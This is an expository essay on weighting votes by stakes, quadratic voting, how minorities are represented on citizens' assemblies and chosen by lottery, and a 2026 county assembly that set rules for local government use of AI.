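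In *Democracy and Proportionality*, Brighouse and Fleurbaey (2010) propose that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. They measure stakes by human flourishing, not just money, and they don't think strong feelings about an issue are enough to justify extra power. Equal voting is the special case where everyone has about the same at stake, which they think is roughly true in a national election. The principle also determines who gets a say, since people with no stake get no power. When only one person has a stake, as with that person's own beliefs, that person decides alone.

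Proportionality could make disputes over who gets a vote less drastic. Berndt Rasmussen (2013), in *Democracy and the Common Good*, reports that about 53% of city voters in Stockholm's referendum on congestion charges said yes, while about 60% of voters said no in separate referendums held by 14 surrounding municipalities. Combined, about 52.5% of the votes were against the charge. If commuters get either a full vote or none, the choice to include or exclude them decides the result. Under proportionality they would get a vote, but it would count for less if the charge affected them less. On these figures, yes would have won if a vote from outside the city had counted for less than about 0.4 of a city vote.

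### Respect, autonomy and better outcomes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey give three grounds for the principle, starting with equal respect. When stakes are very unequal, they consider equal votes disrespectful, because the people a decision affects most are left under the control of people it hardly affects. The common argument that equal respect requires equal votes relies on the assumption that everyone has about the same at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also reject John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes, because expertise gives nobody a right to represent other people's interests.

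The next ground is autonomy, or control over one's own life. Berndt Rasmussen's example of a pub shows how equal votes can reduce it. The customers form three roughly equal groups. One desperately wants to watch the football instead of the golf, another strongly opposes an entrance fee, and the third is allergic to smoke. On each question, the other two groups slightly prefer the opposite. Each group therefore loses the vote that matters most to it, and nobody comes. If each group's stake in its own question is larger than the other two groups' stakes combined, weighting votes by stakes would let every group win the question it cares about most.

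These two arguments show that equal votes can be unfair, but not that power should rise in exact proportion to stakes. For that, Brighouse and Fleurbaey rely on their remaining argument, that proportional votes lead to better outcomes, which they support with a theorem.

### The theorem and the traffic signals

Let I(x) be a number for how well a person's interests would fare under option x. Let f be a concave function, which here means one that rises as I rises, but by less and less. In a choice between options x and y, each person's vote has the weight

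|f(I(x)) − f(I(y))|

A person's stake is the size of the difference the choice would make to them, as adjusted by f. The theorem is that if everyone votes according to their interests, weighted majority rule ranks the options as a prioritarian would. Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, so they prefer the option with the largest sum of f(I) across the population. If f is a straight line, a gain of a given size counts the same for everyone and the ranking is utilitarian.

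The proof is short. Option x wins if the people who do better under x have more total weight than the people who do better under y. Since each weight is the change in that person's f(I), x wins exactly when the adjusted gains from choosing it exceed the adjusted losses, which means x has the larger sum. Every option has a single sum, so x can't beat y, y beat z and z beat x, as sometimes happens with equal votes. But the weights must be calculated separately for each pair of options, because someone may have a lot at stake between x and y and almost nothing between y and z. Ten signal plans would require 45 sets of weights.

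Suppose first that only minutes matter in the town and that f is a straight line. Each walker then has 12 votes to a driver's one, and Slow wins by 1,200 to 900. If each walker lost only 6 minutes under Fast, Fast would win by 900 to 600.

A prioritarian would also ask how much spare time people have to begin with. Suppose that drivers have 100 spare minutes a day under Slow and 101 under Fast, that walkers have 25 under Slow and 19 under Fast, and that f is the square root. A driver's weight is √101 − √100, or about 0.05, and a walker's is √25 − √19, or about 0.64. With 900 drivers and 100 walkers, Fast gets a total weight of about 45 and Slow about 64. Slow now wins, even though the drivers gain more minutes in total than the walkers lose.

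| Weight of each vote | Each walker's loss under Fast | Total for Fast | Total for Slow | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One each | 12 or 6 minutes | 900 | 100 | Fast |
| Minutes | 12 minutes | 900 | 1,200 | Slow |
| Minutes | 6 minutes | 900 | 600 | Fast |
| Change in square root of spare minutes | 6 minutes | 45 | 64 | Slow |

With minutes as weights, Slow wins only if each walker loses more than 9 minutes. With the square root, a loss of about 4.3 minutes is enough. Between those two figures, the result depends on the choice of f, which the theorem does not settle.

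Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even officials who can measure stakes this precisely need a vote, because stakes show the size of a person's interest but not its direction. This argument suits a plan to move a bus stop, where officials may know that residents without cars have the most at stake but not which site they would prefer. It is weaker for the signals, because everyone already knows that Fast hurts the slow walkers. A weighted vote there would mostly repeat the calculation used to set the weights. It would add something only if residents knew things that officials didn't, for example that many of the drivers also walk their children to school.

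### A rival way to weight votes

Angell and Huseby agree that votes should be weighted by stakes, but they object to building a theory of justice into the weights. Under their Independent Proportionality Criterion, a person's weight depends only on how much the decision affects that person's interests relative to everyone else's. It doesn't depend on the person's influence over other decisions or on whether they have less than justice requires. They base this criterion on autonomy and don't claim that it maximises anything.

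One of Angell and Huseby's objections to Brighouse and Fleurbaey is that extra votes for disadvantaged people may not produce justice. A disadvantaged voter might support a candidate with mistaken ideas about justice. If that candidate's policies left the voter even worse off, the voter would get more weight at the next election and could use it to re-elect the same candidate. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that people can misjudge their interests, and hope that well-informed deliberation will reduce the problem, but the theorem assumes that people don't make such mistakes. Angell and Huseby's own criterion is less vulnerable to this objection, because they value people's control over decisions even when people use it badly.

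Their more serious objection is that democracy is supposed to be how people settle disagreements about justice. The town's choice between minutes and square roots is a choice between theories of justice, and when each walker loses 6 minutes, that choice determines the winner before anyone votes. An elected council could reduce this problem by debating the formula in public and fixing it for many future decisions, before anyone knows whom it will favour. But the council would still have to choose the formula by some other rule, presumably one member, one vote.

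Angell and Huseby also claim that Brighouse and Fleurbaey would give a barely affected person more weight than a hugely affected one, if the barely affected person were slightly worse off than justice requires. This doesn't follow from the theorem's formula, which gives a poor person a large weight only if the decision makes a real difference to them. For example, if weights are differences between square roots, someone who moves from 100 to 121 has a weight of 1, while someone worse off who moves from 81 to 82 has a weight of about 0.06.

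A common worry about any such scheme is that the rich would dominate it, since they own more that decisions can affect. Angell and Huseby answer that a large sum of money may matter less to a billionaire than a traditional site matters to a small group of poor people. They add that autonomy is more important for people who have little of it. They distinguish this claim about autonomy from a principle of distributive justice, but it has a similar effect because it gives extra weight to people who are badly off in one respect.

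The energy community with shared solar power shows where these approaches could still differ. The panel owners would gain exactly as much from the owner-first rule as the other households would lose, so a vote weighted by euros would be a tie. If the households without panels were poorer, any formula that gives priority to poorer people would favor the even split. To apply Angell and Huseby's criterion, someone would have to find out how the money affected each household's control over its own life.

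### Who measures the stakes

At least one public utility has weighted votes by a measure of stakes. The Salt River Project in Arizona stored and delivered water to the owners of 236,000 acres of land, and sold electricity to hundreds of thousands of people in and around Phoenix. Only landowners could elect its directors, and those with more acres had more votes. Registered voters challenged this system in *Ball v. James* (1981), but the U.S. Supreme Court held that the district's narrow function and its special relationship with landowners released it from the rule of one person, one vote. Four justices dissented. Acreage may be a fair measure of someone's stake in irrigation water, but tenants who relied on the district's electricity for air conditioning also had a stake in how it was run, and they could not vote.

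*The Axiom of Consent* (2026) warns that a single number may not represent stakes adequately. A decision can affect people in several ways that have no common unit, its effects can be uncertain, and people can misreport them. A monetary measure can leave out a loss of dignity or an irreversible harm. The paper suggests that reporting several measures side by side, or treating the affected groups separately, may be more honest. It also argues that if a right cannot be traded away, officials should remove the options that violate it before weighting votes.

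Often, though, officials need only rough figures. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2024) imagine a referendum on affordable housing in a city where 10% of residents are renters at risk of losing their homes and 90% are owners who worry about property values. Building is worth 100 units of well-being to each renter, and not building is worth 1 unit to each owner. The owners would win an equal vote, although building would produce about 11 times as much benefit. The estimate for renters could be far too high without changing which option is better, since building would still produce more benefit if each renter had only 10 units at stake.

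Flanigan and colleagues also prove that if officials overestimate some people's stakes by up to a given factor, the worst possible loss of welfare grows by no more than that factor. In a choice between two options, errors of up to a factor of two could never lead officials to pick an option with less than half the benefit of the other. Officials could still choose wrongly in close cases. In the town, Slow wins by 1,200 to 900, so overestimating the drivers' gains by slightly more than a third would reverse the result.

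People have a reason to exaggerate if officials ask them to report their own stakes. If every driver claimed to gain 2 minutes, Fast would win by 1,800 to 1,200. *The Price of "One Person, One Vote"* (Azrieli, 2015) shows that when officials fix suitable weights beforehand from other evidence, nobody can do better than to vote for the option they prefer. The town could use recorded waiting times, but drivers and walkers would probably lobby over how it measured them.

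A community can use Azrieli's formulas to calculate what it loses by keeping equal votes. Suppose three people choose between two options and each person is equally likely to prefer either. One person has 3 units at stake and the others have 1 each. If the person with 3 units decides alone, the chosen option is better than the other by 3 units on average. With equal votes, the average is 2.5 units, so a sixth of the benefit is lost. With equal stakes, the loss would be zero. If everyone has the same probability of preferring a given option, the loss grows as stakes become more unequal and shrinks as a landslide becomes more likely. A council could therefore keep equal votes for most decisions and consider weights only where stakes are clearly very unequal.

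Turnout already weights votes crudely by stake, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out, because people with little at stake often don't vote. If all 100 walkers voted but only one driver in ten did, Slow would win by 100 to 90. But people also don't vote because they are ill, busy or unaware of the vote, and slow walkers may find it hardest to reach a polling station.

### Unequal votes among equal citizens

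Even if a town could measure everyone's stakes perfectly, the philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny would object to unequal votes, because they think such votes make relations between citizens unequal. *Differential Voting Weights and Relational Egalitarianism* replies that people with different voting weights can still treat each other as moral and social equals, and that unequal weights are sometimes more just than equal ones.

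This reply is convincing when the weights depend on the decision. A slow walker who has 12 votes on signals might have hardly any on parking charges, whereas Mill's educated voters would have had extra votes on everything. The reply is less convincing when the weights also depend on how well off people are. To use the square-root formula, the town would need a record of who has little spare time, and giving someone extra votes would officially label their life as going badly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey refuse to grade adults by moral competence for a similar reason, because a publicly acknowledged low status would hurt people. Angell and Huseby note that collecting the data might also intrude on privacy.

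A town could avoid labelling individuals by putting the weights into the signal software instead of the ballot. Each resident would have one vote on general principles, and the software would count a minute of waiting on foot as, say, two minutes in a car. However, the 900 drivers could still vote for a principle that gave walkers' time a low weight.

In *Reconciling Power and Equality*, O'Neill and Peleg (2000) describe a compromise they learned of through a dispute in a seventeenth-century Moravian congregation. Forty of the 45 members had voted for one candidate for shamash, the synagogue's caretaker, but the five opponents included a rich man and his two sons. In the compromise, officials count the votes twice, once with equal weights and once with weights based on financial contributions or another objective measure. A proposal passes only if it wins both counts. With minutes as the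 measure, a proposal to change the town's signals from Slow to Fast would fail the weighted count, and one to change them from Fast to Slow would fail the equal count. The town would keep whichever setting it already had, so the engineers who chose it would in effect have made the decision.

### Quadratic voting and strength of feeling

Another approach is to let voters show how much they care. *Metric Distortion with Preference Intensities* (2026) studies ballots on which people may mark a preference as strong. It finds that a voting rule that ignores these marks can lose a great deal of efficiency, even when marking is voluntary. But if marking a preference as strong has no downside, people who want to win have a reason to mark even their weak preferences.

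Quadratic voting discourages people from exaggerating their stakes by charging them for votes. The total price is the square of the number of votes they buy. The legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl make the case for it in *Voting Squared* (2015), arguing that equal votes lead to a tyranny of the majority because they ignore the strength of people's interests. In *quadratic voting*, Posner gives the example of 3 votes for $9. The first vote costs $1, the second $3 and the third $5. People keep buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth to them, so someone who cares twice as much buys about twice as many. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) cites a proof by Steven Lalley and Weyl that, under certain conditions, this rule produces the utilitarian result. One condition is that voters agree on the chance that an extra vote will change the outcome.

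A euro matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. As Flanigan and colleagues point out, poorer voters may therefore buy fewer votes when votes are sold for money, and the method will underestimate their stakes. Suppose again that Fast delays each walker by 12 minutes. If everyone would pay the same amount to save a minute, each walker buys 12 times as many votes as a driver and Slow wins. If the walkers are poorer and would pay only half as much per minute, each buys 6 times as many votes as a driver. Fast then wins by a ratio of 900 to 600, although the walkers still lose the same 12 minutes.

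A town could instead give everyone the same number of free credits to spend across several issues. Suppose each resident has 100 credits for two issues, the signals and pothole repair. The walkers have no stake in the potholes, so they spend everything on the signals and get 10 votes each. The drivers have three times as much at stake in the potholes as in the signals, so they spend 90 credits on potholes and 10 on signals, which gives each of them about 3.2 votes on the signals. Fast wins by about 2,850 votes to 1,000. The walkers spend all their credits and still can't show that they have 12 times as much at stake in the signals as the drivers. Equal credits show which issues matter most to each person, but not whether an issue matters more to one person than to another.

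In *Equality of Power and Fair Public Decision-making*, Immorlica, Plaut and Weyl consider this a general limit, since it is usually impossible to learn the absolute scale of people's utilities without payments. They propose a different ideal, under which each person may impose the same burden on everyone else. Goodin and Tanasoca likewise want to give everyone the same total voting power to divide among the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object that this treats equal votes as an end in itself, when votes are meant to give people some control over their lives.

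Flanigan and colleagues suggest choosing the issues so that everyone has about the same total at stake. A ballot on public transport could also include potholes, for example, so that people with and without cars would each have something important to vote on. But people who drive and live beside a planned bus stop would have a lot at stake in both issues. Adding another issue to balance their stakes might unbalance everyone else's. Whoever chose the issues would also have a lot of influence over the results.

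Even a perfect version of quadratic voting would measure how strongly people want an option, not how much better or worse off it would make them. A driver may be furious about losing one minute, while a walker who has put up with long waits for years may hardly complain. Someone with nothing at stake could spend every credit on a preference about how other people live. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom Posner quotes in *Tyler Cowen on quadratic voting*, fears that the method would encourage intense minorities and help them recruit members and raise money. Timing the waits at the crossing would give better evidence of the walkers' stakes than counting the credits they spend, but the walkers would still have to explain what losing 12 minutes a day prevents them from doing.

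## How affected people are represented and who can speak for them

If the slow walkers are absent when the town council chooses between Fast and Slow, someone else has to speak for them. The simplest arrangement is to rely on everybody else's goodwill, which only helps if people in a majority can tell what a minority wants. Few drivers want slow walkers to suffer, and a driver can try to imagine standing at crossings for 12 extra minutes a day. Researchers can check how well people understand another group's wishes by asking them to predict that group's answers.

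### Can a majority judge what a minority wants?

Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, ran this check on welfare benefits. An AI system may decide claims faster than public servants but may also reject more people who are entitled to help. In three studies in the US and the UK, the researchers asked 3,249 people, some of them benefit claimants, how they would trade speed against accuracy.

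The first study had 987 participants who matched the US population on age, sex and ethnicity, and about 20% were claimants. Each participant compared a public servant, who took 8 weeks, with 36 versions of an AI program that were 1 to 6 weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. For each version, they answered on a scale from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). About half answered for themselves, and the rest answered as they thought someone in the other group would.

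People who answered for themselves would accept about 2.4 percentage points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were less willing than non-claimants to let the AI decide in all 36 versions, by 5.9 points on average. Non-claimants guessed 6.4 points too high when predicting claimants' answers, and claimants guessed 4.8 points too low when predicting non-claimants'.

The second study had 1,462 participants in the UK, 48% of whom received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes. The AI cut a 4-week wait by up to 3 weeks but made up to 20% more false rejections. Participants would accept 5 points more false rejections for each week saved. Claimants were again less willing than non-claimants to use the AI, by 5.7 points. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness by 4.2 points, while claimants underestimated non-claimants' willingness by 0.9 points, which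 is not statistically different from zero.

Subtracting these errors from the real gaps shows how far apart each group believed the two groups to be.

| Study | Actual gap | Gap implied by non-claimants' guesses | Gap implied by claimants' guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, representative sample | 5.9 | −0.5 | 1.1 |
| UK, balanced sample | 5.7 | 1.5 | 4.8 |

In the US, claimants and non-claimants each assumed that the other group thought much as they did. In the UK, only the non-claimants made this mistake. The evidence that claimants understand non-claimants better than non-claimants understand them therefore comes mainly from the UK study, which also had far more claimants making predictions.

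Dong and colleagues tried to improve the guesses in the UK by paying 3 pence for each one within 5 points of the other group's average, but non-claimants still guessed too high. This was a weak test of payment, because there was no unpaid group for comparison and a guess 4.2 points too high would still have earned the bonus. Non-claimants who had claimed other benefits in the past, knew a claimant or expected to claim soon did not predict detectably better than other non-claimants.

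In the UK study, some participants were also told that claimants could appeal to a public servant. They believed this, but it did not significantly change their willingness to use the AI. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary for the public, reports a slight rise in trust, which is at most a small exception to this result. Even when the AI was exactly as fast and accurate as a public servant, the average answer was 45.4, slightly on the human side of the scale.

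These gaps are small. In that equal-performance case, the standard deviation of people's answers was 28.7 points, about five times the gap between the groups. If both groups' answers follow a bell curve with that spread, a randomly chosen claimant would be more reluctant than a randomly chosen non-claimant about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups were identical. Most of the disagreement is within each group, so a single claimant could easily give officials the wrong idea of what claimants want.

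But a small gap can shift policy in one direction. Claimants were 21% of the Americans who answered for themselves, so the overall average was about 1.2 points from the non-claimants' average and 4.7 points from the claimants'. An agency that followed the overall average would stay fairly close to the preferences of non-claimants, who don't use the service. The scale also doesn't measure how much people stand to lose, only what they prefer. Two people may both mark 40, even if a wrongful rejection would leave only one of them unable to pay the rent.

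The third study helps explain the gap. In a conjoint experiment, 800 Americans, half of them claimants, chose between pairs of AI programs so that researchers could estimate how much each feature contributed to their choices. The programs cut a wait of 40 working days by up to half and raised a false rejection rate of 30% to as much as 45%. Claimants and non-claimants gave accuracy similar weight, but claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did. An official who assumed that people short of money mainly wanted a quick decision would be giving up accuracy for speed, which claimants value less than other people do.

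Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants cared about both speed and accuracy. Claimants estimated fairly well how much non-claimants cared about speed, but underestimated how much they cared about accuracy by 8.0 points, almost as much as the non-claimants' largest error of 8.2. This makes the claim that claimants have better insight less convincing, but it doesn't support the idea that non-claimants can speak for claimants.

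All three studies recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, so they probably missed claimants who have trouble using a computer. Those claimants may also be the ones an automated system would serve worst. The choices participants made were also hypothetical. A welfare office could run the same test on its own claimants before it buys a system, and it would learn more from their answers than from its staff's guesses.

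### Resembling, authorising and answering

Officials can use a survey to learn what claimants think of the options on a list. But claimants also need representatives who can object to the list itself, question a vendor or notice six months later that the system has changed.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* summarises several meanings of representation distinguished by the political theorist Hanna Pitkin. A representative may resemble a group, for example by sharing its experiences. The group may have authorised the representative, as voters do in an election. The representative may be accountable to the group, which can mean having to explain decisions to its members or facing removal by them. A representative can meet any one of these conditions without the others, and none guarantees that the representative will advance the group's interests.

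Suppose the town council appoints a retired postman who uses a walking frame to speak for the slow walkers. He resembles them, but they did not choose him and cannot dismiss him. If they elected a young lawyer instead, she would have their authority and would answer to them, but she would have to learn from them what the crossings are like.

Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that it is most valuable for representatives to resemble the people they represent in circumstances such as mistrust between groups, because people communicate better with a representative who is like them. Resemblance also matters more when a group's interests are "uncrystallized", meaning that it has no settled positions an outsider could study, so the representative has to draw on experience. Both circumstances often apply to welfare AI. Claimants may have good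 reason to distrust the office that checks them, and few will have a worked-out view of a risk-scoring model before the office proposes one. The UK results suggest that the experience should be recent and specific, since having once claimed a different benefit did not noticeably help people predict what current claimants wanted.

Elected councillors have the clearest authority, but it comes from the whole electorate, which can also remove them. If slow walkers are 10% of voters and live all over town, a councillor can ignore them at little risk. Voters also have only one vote every few years to cover schools, taxes and everything else. In later work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, Mansbridge points out that voters can rely less on punishment if they choose someone who already wants what they want, but this only helps a group with enough votes to choose somebody.

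Advocacy groups can follow a system for years and learn its details, which few individual claimants have time to do. But *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation* explains that unelected representatives may lack both the prior authorisation and later accountability that elections are supposed to provide. They may also decide for themselves whom they speak for. An organisation might tell the council that disabled people want level kerbs, which help wheelchair users, although some blind people use a raised kerb to find the edge of the road. The council can ask the organisation how many members it has, whether they elect its leaders and who pays for it. If the answers are poor, the organisation may still be right about the kerbs, but the council should treat its claims as evidence, not as disabled people's consent.

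A client council is a standing body of people who use a service, such as Amsterdam's Participation Council for people on welfare. Its members have current experience of the service, and they can stay long enough to see whether officials keep their promises. But if the welfare office appoints them, it can choose people who are easy to work with. Members may also hesitate to criticise an office that decides their benefits. Letting clients elect the members would give the council more authority, although turnout might be low and some clients would not want to say publicly that they are on welfare.

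| Representative | Resembles the group? | Who gives it authority? | Who can hold it to account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elected councillor | Often not | The whole electorate | The whole electorate |
| Advocacy group | Varies | Its members, or nobody | Its members, board or donors |
| Client council | Yes, if current clients sit on it | Clients or the agency, depending on who picks it | The same people |
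| Panel chosen by lottery | Resembles the population on selected traits | The public body that sets up the lottery | Nobody can vote members out, but they can explain their reasons |
| AI representative | Only as well as the interview and the model allow | The person it interviewed | That person, if they can read and correct what it said |

A public body can combine these, and probably should for a system like welfare checks. A client council could examine the design over several months while an advocacy group tests the vendor's claims, and the elected council would still take responsibility for the decision. If the authority needs an Indigenous people's consent, though, sharing that people's background does not entitle someone to give it. The UN Declaration refers to a people's own representative institutions, and two Indigenous members of a panel chosen by lottery would not meet that standard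 because their community did not authorise them.

### How often chance leaves a minority out

Sortition means choosing a panel by lottery, often with quotas so that it resembles the population. Panels typically have 30 to 150 members (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). The members usually hear from experts, discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations. Irish panels of this kind led to the legalisation of same-sex marriage and abortion. Some philosophers think a lottery can itself authorise representatives, since nobody can buy a place or campaign for one.

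Suppose organisers draw 40 people purely at random from a large population. If a minority is a share *p* of that population, the chance that the panel has no member of it is

(1 − *p*)⁴⁰

A random panel of 40 has about a 45% chance (0.98⁴⁰) of including nobody from a 2% minority. For a 10% minority, such as the slow walkers, the chance is about 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). To bring the chance of missing the 2% group below 5%, the panel would need 149 members, which is about as large as these assemblies usually get.

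The 2% group would have exactly one member on the panel about 36% of the time, and two or more only 19% of the time. A lone member may not be typical of the group, and other members may still treat that person's opinion as the group's. This is risky because, in the welfare studies, claimants differed from one another much more than the average claimant differed from the average non-claimant.

Organisers can remove the 1.5% risk with a quota that guarantees slow walkers at least four of the 40 seats. Quotas work less well for very small groups, because a 2% group's proportional share of 40 seats is only 0.8 of a seat. Organisers also cannot set a quota for every small group, since each new quota makes it harder to find a panel that satisfies all of them.

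### Selecting a panel from volunteers

Organisers of citizens' assemblies cannot draw members straight from the population, because most people decline. Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021), in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, describe how organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen people, of whom typically 2% to 5% respond, and then draw the panel from those who volunteer. Some groups, such as college graduates, are more likely to volunteer, so organisers need quotas to correct the balance.

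The correction gives volunteers unequal chances of selection. Suppose 200 people volunteer, 150 of them graduates, and the quotas require 20 graduates and 20 non-graduates. Each non-graduate has a 40% chance of selection and each graduate about 13%. The quotas make that much inequality unavoidable. But older selection algorithms picked members one at a time, avoiding people who seemed likely to break a quota later, without controlling each volunteer's overall chance. Some volunteers had almost no chance, even though the quotas did not require this.

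Quotas can give volunteers unequal chances of joining a panel, even when organisers choose at random. In an invented example, 20 people volunteer for a panel of two, which must have one woman and one man, and one graduate and one non-graduate. The volunteers are 9 women with degrees, 9 men without degrees, 1 woman without a degree and 1 man with a degree. Any of the 9 women with degrees can serve with any of the 9 men without, which makes 81 possible panels, but the remaining woman and man can serve only with each other. If organisers choose among the 82 valid panels at random, those two each have a 1.2% chance of serving, and everyone else has about 11%. If organisers instead give that pair a 10% chance and divide the other 90% equally among the remaining 81 panels, every volunteer has a 10% chance.

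Flanigan and colleagues designed an algorithm called LEXIMIN that finds such probabilities for real panels. It raises the lowest individual chance of selection as far as the quotas allow, then the second-lowest, and so on. Listing every valid panel would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with a few and keeps adding whichever would most improve fairness, until no further panel helps. It then draws one panel at random, using the calculated probabilities.

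The researchers compared LEXIMIN with an older algorithm on data from ten real assemblies. In the largest pool, 1,727 people had volunteered for 110 seats, an average chance of 6.4%. The older algorithm gave at least one person a chance of 0.03% or less, while LEXIMIN gave everyone at least 2.6%. For an assembly in Michigan, organisers turned the result into 1,000 numbered panels, so volunteers could check their own chances by counting the panels they were on. The organisers then drew the three digits of the chosen panel's number in a live broadcast.

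The people with the lowest chances of selection under the older algorithm tended to have many traits that were common among volunteers. LEXIMIN therefore makes the lottery fairer to volunteers, but it does not itself give a minority more seats. That depends on the quotas, and organisers choose which traits get one.

How a panel is drawn also affects groups that no quota covers. *Maximally Random Sortition* (de Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) points out that widely used methods like LEXIMIN choose among only a small number of panels, so the selection of several volunteers can be closely linked, for example if they appear only on the same panels. The paper proposes making the choice as random as possible within the quotas. Without further constraints, this means choosing uniformly among all valid panels, which de Azevedo and Gölz managed for 78 of 86 real selection problems. When they hid one category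 of quotas, such as age, from the algorithms, their algorithms were more likely than the others to meet those quotas by chance. But a uniform choice leaves two volunteers in the small example above with a 1.2% chance of selection. A second version of the algorithm lets organisers fix individual chances first and then randomises as much as possible, which seems the better default for a public body.

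### Extra seats for a small group

Organisers can also oversample a group, giving it more seats than its share of the population. One reason is that a larger sample gives a more precise estimate of the group's answers. In the first welfare study, 95 claimants predicted non-claimants' answers and 386 non-claimants predicted claimants' answers, so the claimants' average prediction was about half as precise. Dong and colleagues then recruited roughly equal numbers from each group. The problem is worse for smaller minorities. An ordinary survey of 1,000 people would include about 20 members of a group that makes up 2% of the population, and their answers could have a margin of error of up to 22 percentage points either way.

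Oversampling also changes a panel's discussion. If 40 members, four of them slow walkers, sit at eight tables of five, at least half the tables will discuss the crossings without a slow walker. With ten slow walkers, every table could have one.

With ten of the 40 seats, slow walkers would have a quarter of the votes despite being a tenth of the town. The organisers can correct this by weighting the votes while keeping all ten in the discussion. If each slow walker's vote counts as 0.4 and each other member's as 1.2, the slow walkers have 4 votes out of 40, which matches their share of the population. Members may dislike visibly unequal votes, and the objections to unequal voting weights apply here too. A simpler method is to keep votes equal and report the slow walkers' result separately, so that the town council can see whether the people with the most at stake agreed with the rest.

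### People who volunteer and people who drop out

Quotas correct only for the traits they cover. Suppose 10% of a county's residents strongly oppose government use of AI and are three times as likely as everyone else to answer an invitation to discuss it. They would then make up 25% of the volunteers. Quotas for age, gender and education might leave that figure almost unchanged, because strong opponents can be of any age, gender or level of education. Organisers could add a quota for attitudes to AI, but they would first need a good survey to find the right proportion.

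Selection bias also occurs within a minority. A quota for welfare claimants might fill up with those who can spare several weekends, speak the local language well and feel comfortable in a public meeting. Paying panel members and providing childcare and interpreters reduce this bias but can't remove it. For example, a panel member who cares for a disabled parent may need a substitute carer more than the money.

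Some people also drop out after being selected for a citizens' assembly. Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025), in *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, collected records from 25 assemblies in the US and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates. The researchers suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift. If an assembly selected four slow walkers and each had a one-in-four chance of dropping out, all four would turn up only about 32% of the time.

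Many organisers keep alternates, but they usually guess which ones they will need. Assos and colleagues use past records to estimate each member's chance of leaving, and choose the alternates that would best restore the quotas across many simulated dropouts. In tests on real data, this kept panels closer to their quotas than existing methods did, with fewer alternates. But the method still replaces a young renter who drops out with another who can attend, and the two may differ in the ways that made the first one leave.

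### Snohomish County's assembly on AI

In 2026, Snohomish County in Washington State asked residents chosen by lottery how its government should use AI. Journalists had reported in 2025 that city workers in the region were using ChatGPT for emails, speeches and policy drafts. The county council voted 3–1 to support an assembly, according to HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026). Civic Genius, a programme of the National Civic League, ran the assembly over three weekends in May and June.

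The organisers tried to reach people who don't usually take part. Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* reports that they posted 15,000 letters and delivered about 250 more by hand to social service organisations and care providers, partly to reach people without a permanent address. They paid each member $500 and provided childcare. The members included a retired engineer, a social worker, a teacher and a police officer in training, and some members wanted the county to use no AI at all.

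Accounts differ about how many people took part. The National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI* and New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* both give 40, but KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by reporters who attended the sessions, gives 29. If the assembly did shrink from 40 to 29, it lost more than a quarter of its members, and the organisers should publish who left. A purely random panel of 40 has a 45% chance of including no one from a group that makes up 2% of the population, and a panel of 29 has a 56% chance.

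Members learned that the county was already using AI in several services. Its tools included licence plate cameras and software that helps emergency operators decide what to ask callers. One member asked why the members were there if the county had already started. Their recommendations came too late to affect whether the county introduced those tools, but it could still change how it uses them or stop using them.

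On the last day, members voted anonymously by phone, and a proposal needed 80% support to pass. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals, including leaving final decisions to humans, telling residents when they are dealing with an AI, and creating an oversight board of experts, residents and county staff. A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace a whole department or type of job, received 79%, which was one vote short if all 29 members voted. Proposals with between 50% and 80% support still went into the final report, listed as having "broad support".

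To help assembly members understand other people's perspectives, the facilitators had them act out scenes such as a caller with a heart attack trying to get help from an unhelpful AI operator. The welfare studies give some reason to doubt that this worked, because non-claimants misjudged claimants even when they were paid for accuracy. Three weekends of acting and talking may work better than a survey, but nobody tested whether the members became better at predicting what frequent emergency callers want. The assembly could also have invited some of those callers to speak.

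The criteria HeraldNet listed beforehand for selecting the panel were demographic, such as gender, race and location. A panel chosen this way is suitable for setting general principles, like telling people when they are talking to a machine, but less suitable for setting an error limit for a particular service. Some members proposed that the county stop using any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%. The right limit depends on what an error does, and the people who would suffer from it know the most about that.

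The organisers also controlled what the members discussed. Jessica Rhodes, a member who worried about the environmental effects of data centres, complained that facilitators kept steering the group back to the official question. *Citizens work together to come up with their county's AI policies* (Sanford, 2026) quotes the director of Civic Genius, who defended this as keeping to the question the council wanted guidance on. Rhodes and a few others wrote their own environmental recommendations, and the facilitators eventually agreed to attach them as an appendix. County staff did not speak to the assembly. The county executive's office said this protected the assembly's independence, but it meant members could not question the people who used the tools.

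Several panel members changed their minds. Hillary Moralez arrived hoping to stop the county's use of AI and came to see how it could help with translation. Deliberation should work this way, but it weakens the claim that the panel resembles the county. Most opponents of AI who weren't on the panel have not heard what Moralez heard, and they may not accept her new view as representing theirs. The panel can represent what residents might think after three weekends of study, and it needs to explain its reasons to those who haven't done that study.

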